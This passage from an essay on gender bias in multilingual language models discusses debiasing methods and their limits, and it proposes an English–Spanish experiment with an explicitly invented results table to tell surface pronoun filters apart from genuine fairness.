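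Instructions can also make the average look better while making individual choices worse. The World Bank researchers told the models to include "diverse and balanced representation across genders", which pushed seven of the eight too far towards women. GPT-5.1 no longer defaulted to men, but its choices stopped matching local surveys of who does the work. The correlation fell from a moderate 0.45 to −0.22.

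*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) explains the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have more than it lists rules. It describes what Anthropic intends, so it is not evidence of how the models behave in different languages.

Editing a representation that several languages share could also succeed across languages. Unlike a rule about words, such an edit can affect forms the developer never listed. Limisiewicz and colleagues reduced stereotyping in Russian translations without using any Russian prompts. But such an edit may remove only the part of the bias that the developer measured.

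*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this with word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. After debiasing with one projection method, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it stayed close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The researchers had a program sort the 1,000 words that had been most biased into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender bias 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 89 per cent accuracy.

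These vectors are much simpler than those in a modern model, and they may be a poor guide to what a model writes. In *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) cite several studies in which bias measured inside a model correlated poorly with bias in its output. But if an edited model behaved fairly in new tasks and in languages the developer never used, there would be little reason to deny that it had a disposition to be fair just because an engineer put it there.

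### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

Suppose researchers ask a model to write short references for people in stereotypically male jobs. A filter bans "he", "she" and their other forms in English text. It can't apply to Spanish text, where *he* means "I have". The researchers run every request in English and Spanish, with the filter on and off.

Half of the requests don't indicate the person's gender. The English version uses "the person who leads the engineering team" and the Spanish uses *quien dirige el equipo de ingeniería*, which is equally neutral. The score, called the masculine lead, is the percentage of references that refer to the person as a man minus the percentage that refer to the person as a woman. Neutral references count towards neither percentage.

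The other half come in pairs that differ only in the title, "Mr" or "Ms" in English and *el señor* or *la señora* in Spanish. A pair is correct if both references use the stated gender. The model also writes Spanish sentences about objects such as tables and books, which test its grammatical agreement without involving stereotypes about people.

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Condition | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
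|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, gender unstated, filter on: masculine lead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English, gender unstated, filter off: masculine lead | 60 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Spanish, gender unstated, filter on or off: masculine lead | 70 | 6 | 68 | 40 |
| English, gender stated, filter off: pairs right | 90% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Spanish, gender stated, filter on or off: pairs right | 55% | 94% | 57% | 30% |
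| Spanish agreement in sentences about things | 97% | 97% | 97% | 61% |

When the filter is on, requests that state a person's gender are not a useful test of the model in English. The model can't write "she" even when the request uses "Ms", so the result would show only how blunt the filter is.

A tester who saw only the results with the filter on would find almost the same failure in Models A and C, with a gap between the languages of 70 points in one and 68 in the other. The results with the filter off divide that gap into two parts:

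Spanish − English with filter = (English without filter − English with filter) + (Spanish − English without filter)

Model A has a gap of 70, of which 60 comes from the filter and 10 from the model writing differently in the two languages, so its fairness in English was mostly a surface constraint. Model C has a gap of 68, of which only 5 comes from the filter and 63 from the model writing differently in the two languages. Model B is fair in both. Model D makes so many agreement errors with words for objects such as tables and books that its Spanish results are weak evidence of how it treats people.

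Model C could still have learned a narrow rule in training, such as always writing "they" for an unnamed person. An English task without gendered words would help to distinguish such a rule from a broader tendency. The researchers could describe two equally qualified people, Julia and Ben, and ask the model which one should lead a project. If Model C picks the man about half the time over many such pairs, its fairness in English goes beyond pronouns, but if it picks the man 80 per cent of the time, a rule about wording is the better explanation.

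The same requests should cover stereotypically female jobs, scored separately. If the scores were combined, a model that makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman would have an average lead of zero. Adding Persian would help isolate the effect of grammar, since a Persian reference can leave gender out without rewording. Speakers of each language should check the requests and read the references in the original.

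The sample has to be fairly large. Even with 400 independent references per condition, all expressing a gender, random variation can move the masculine lead by about 10 points in either direction, so the difference between 4 and 6 for Model B would be too small to distinguish from chance. Repeating one request 400 times would not be enough, because the result might depend on how that request is worded.

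Experiments of this kind are rare. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed research on bias outside English and found few attempts to reduce it across several languages. Outside researchers can run the full comparison on models whose weights are public, but they can't switch off the filters in a commercial chatbot, so only the developer can supply the unfiltered results for the most widely used systems.
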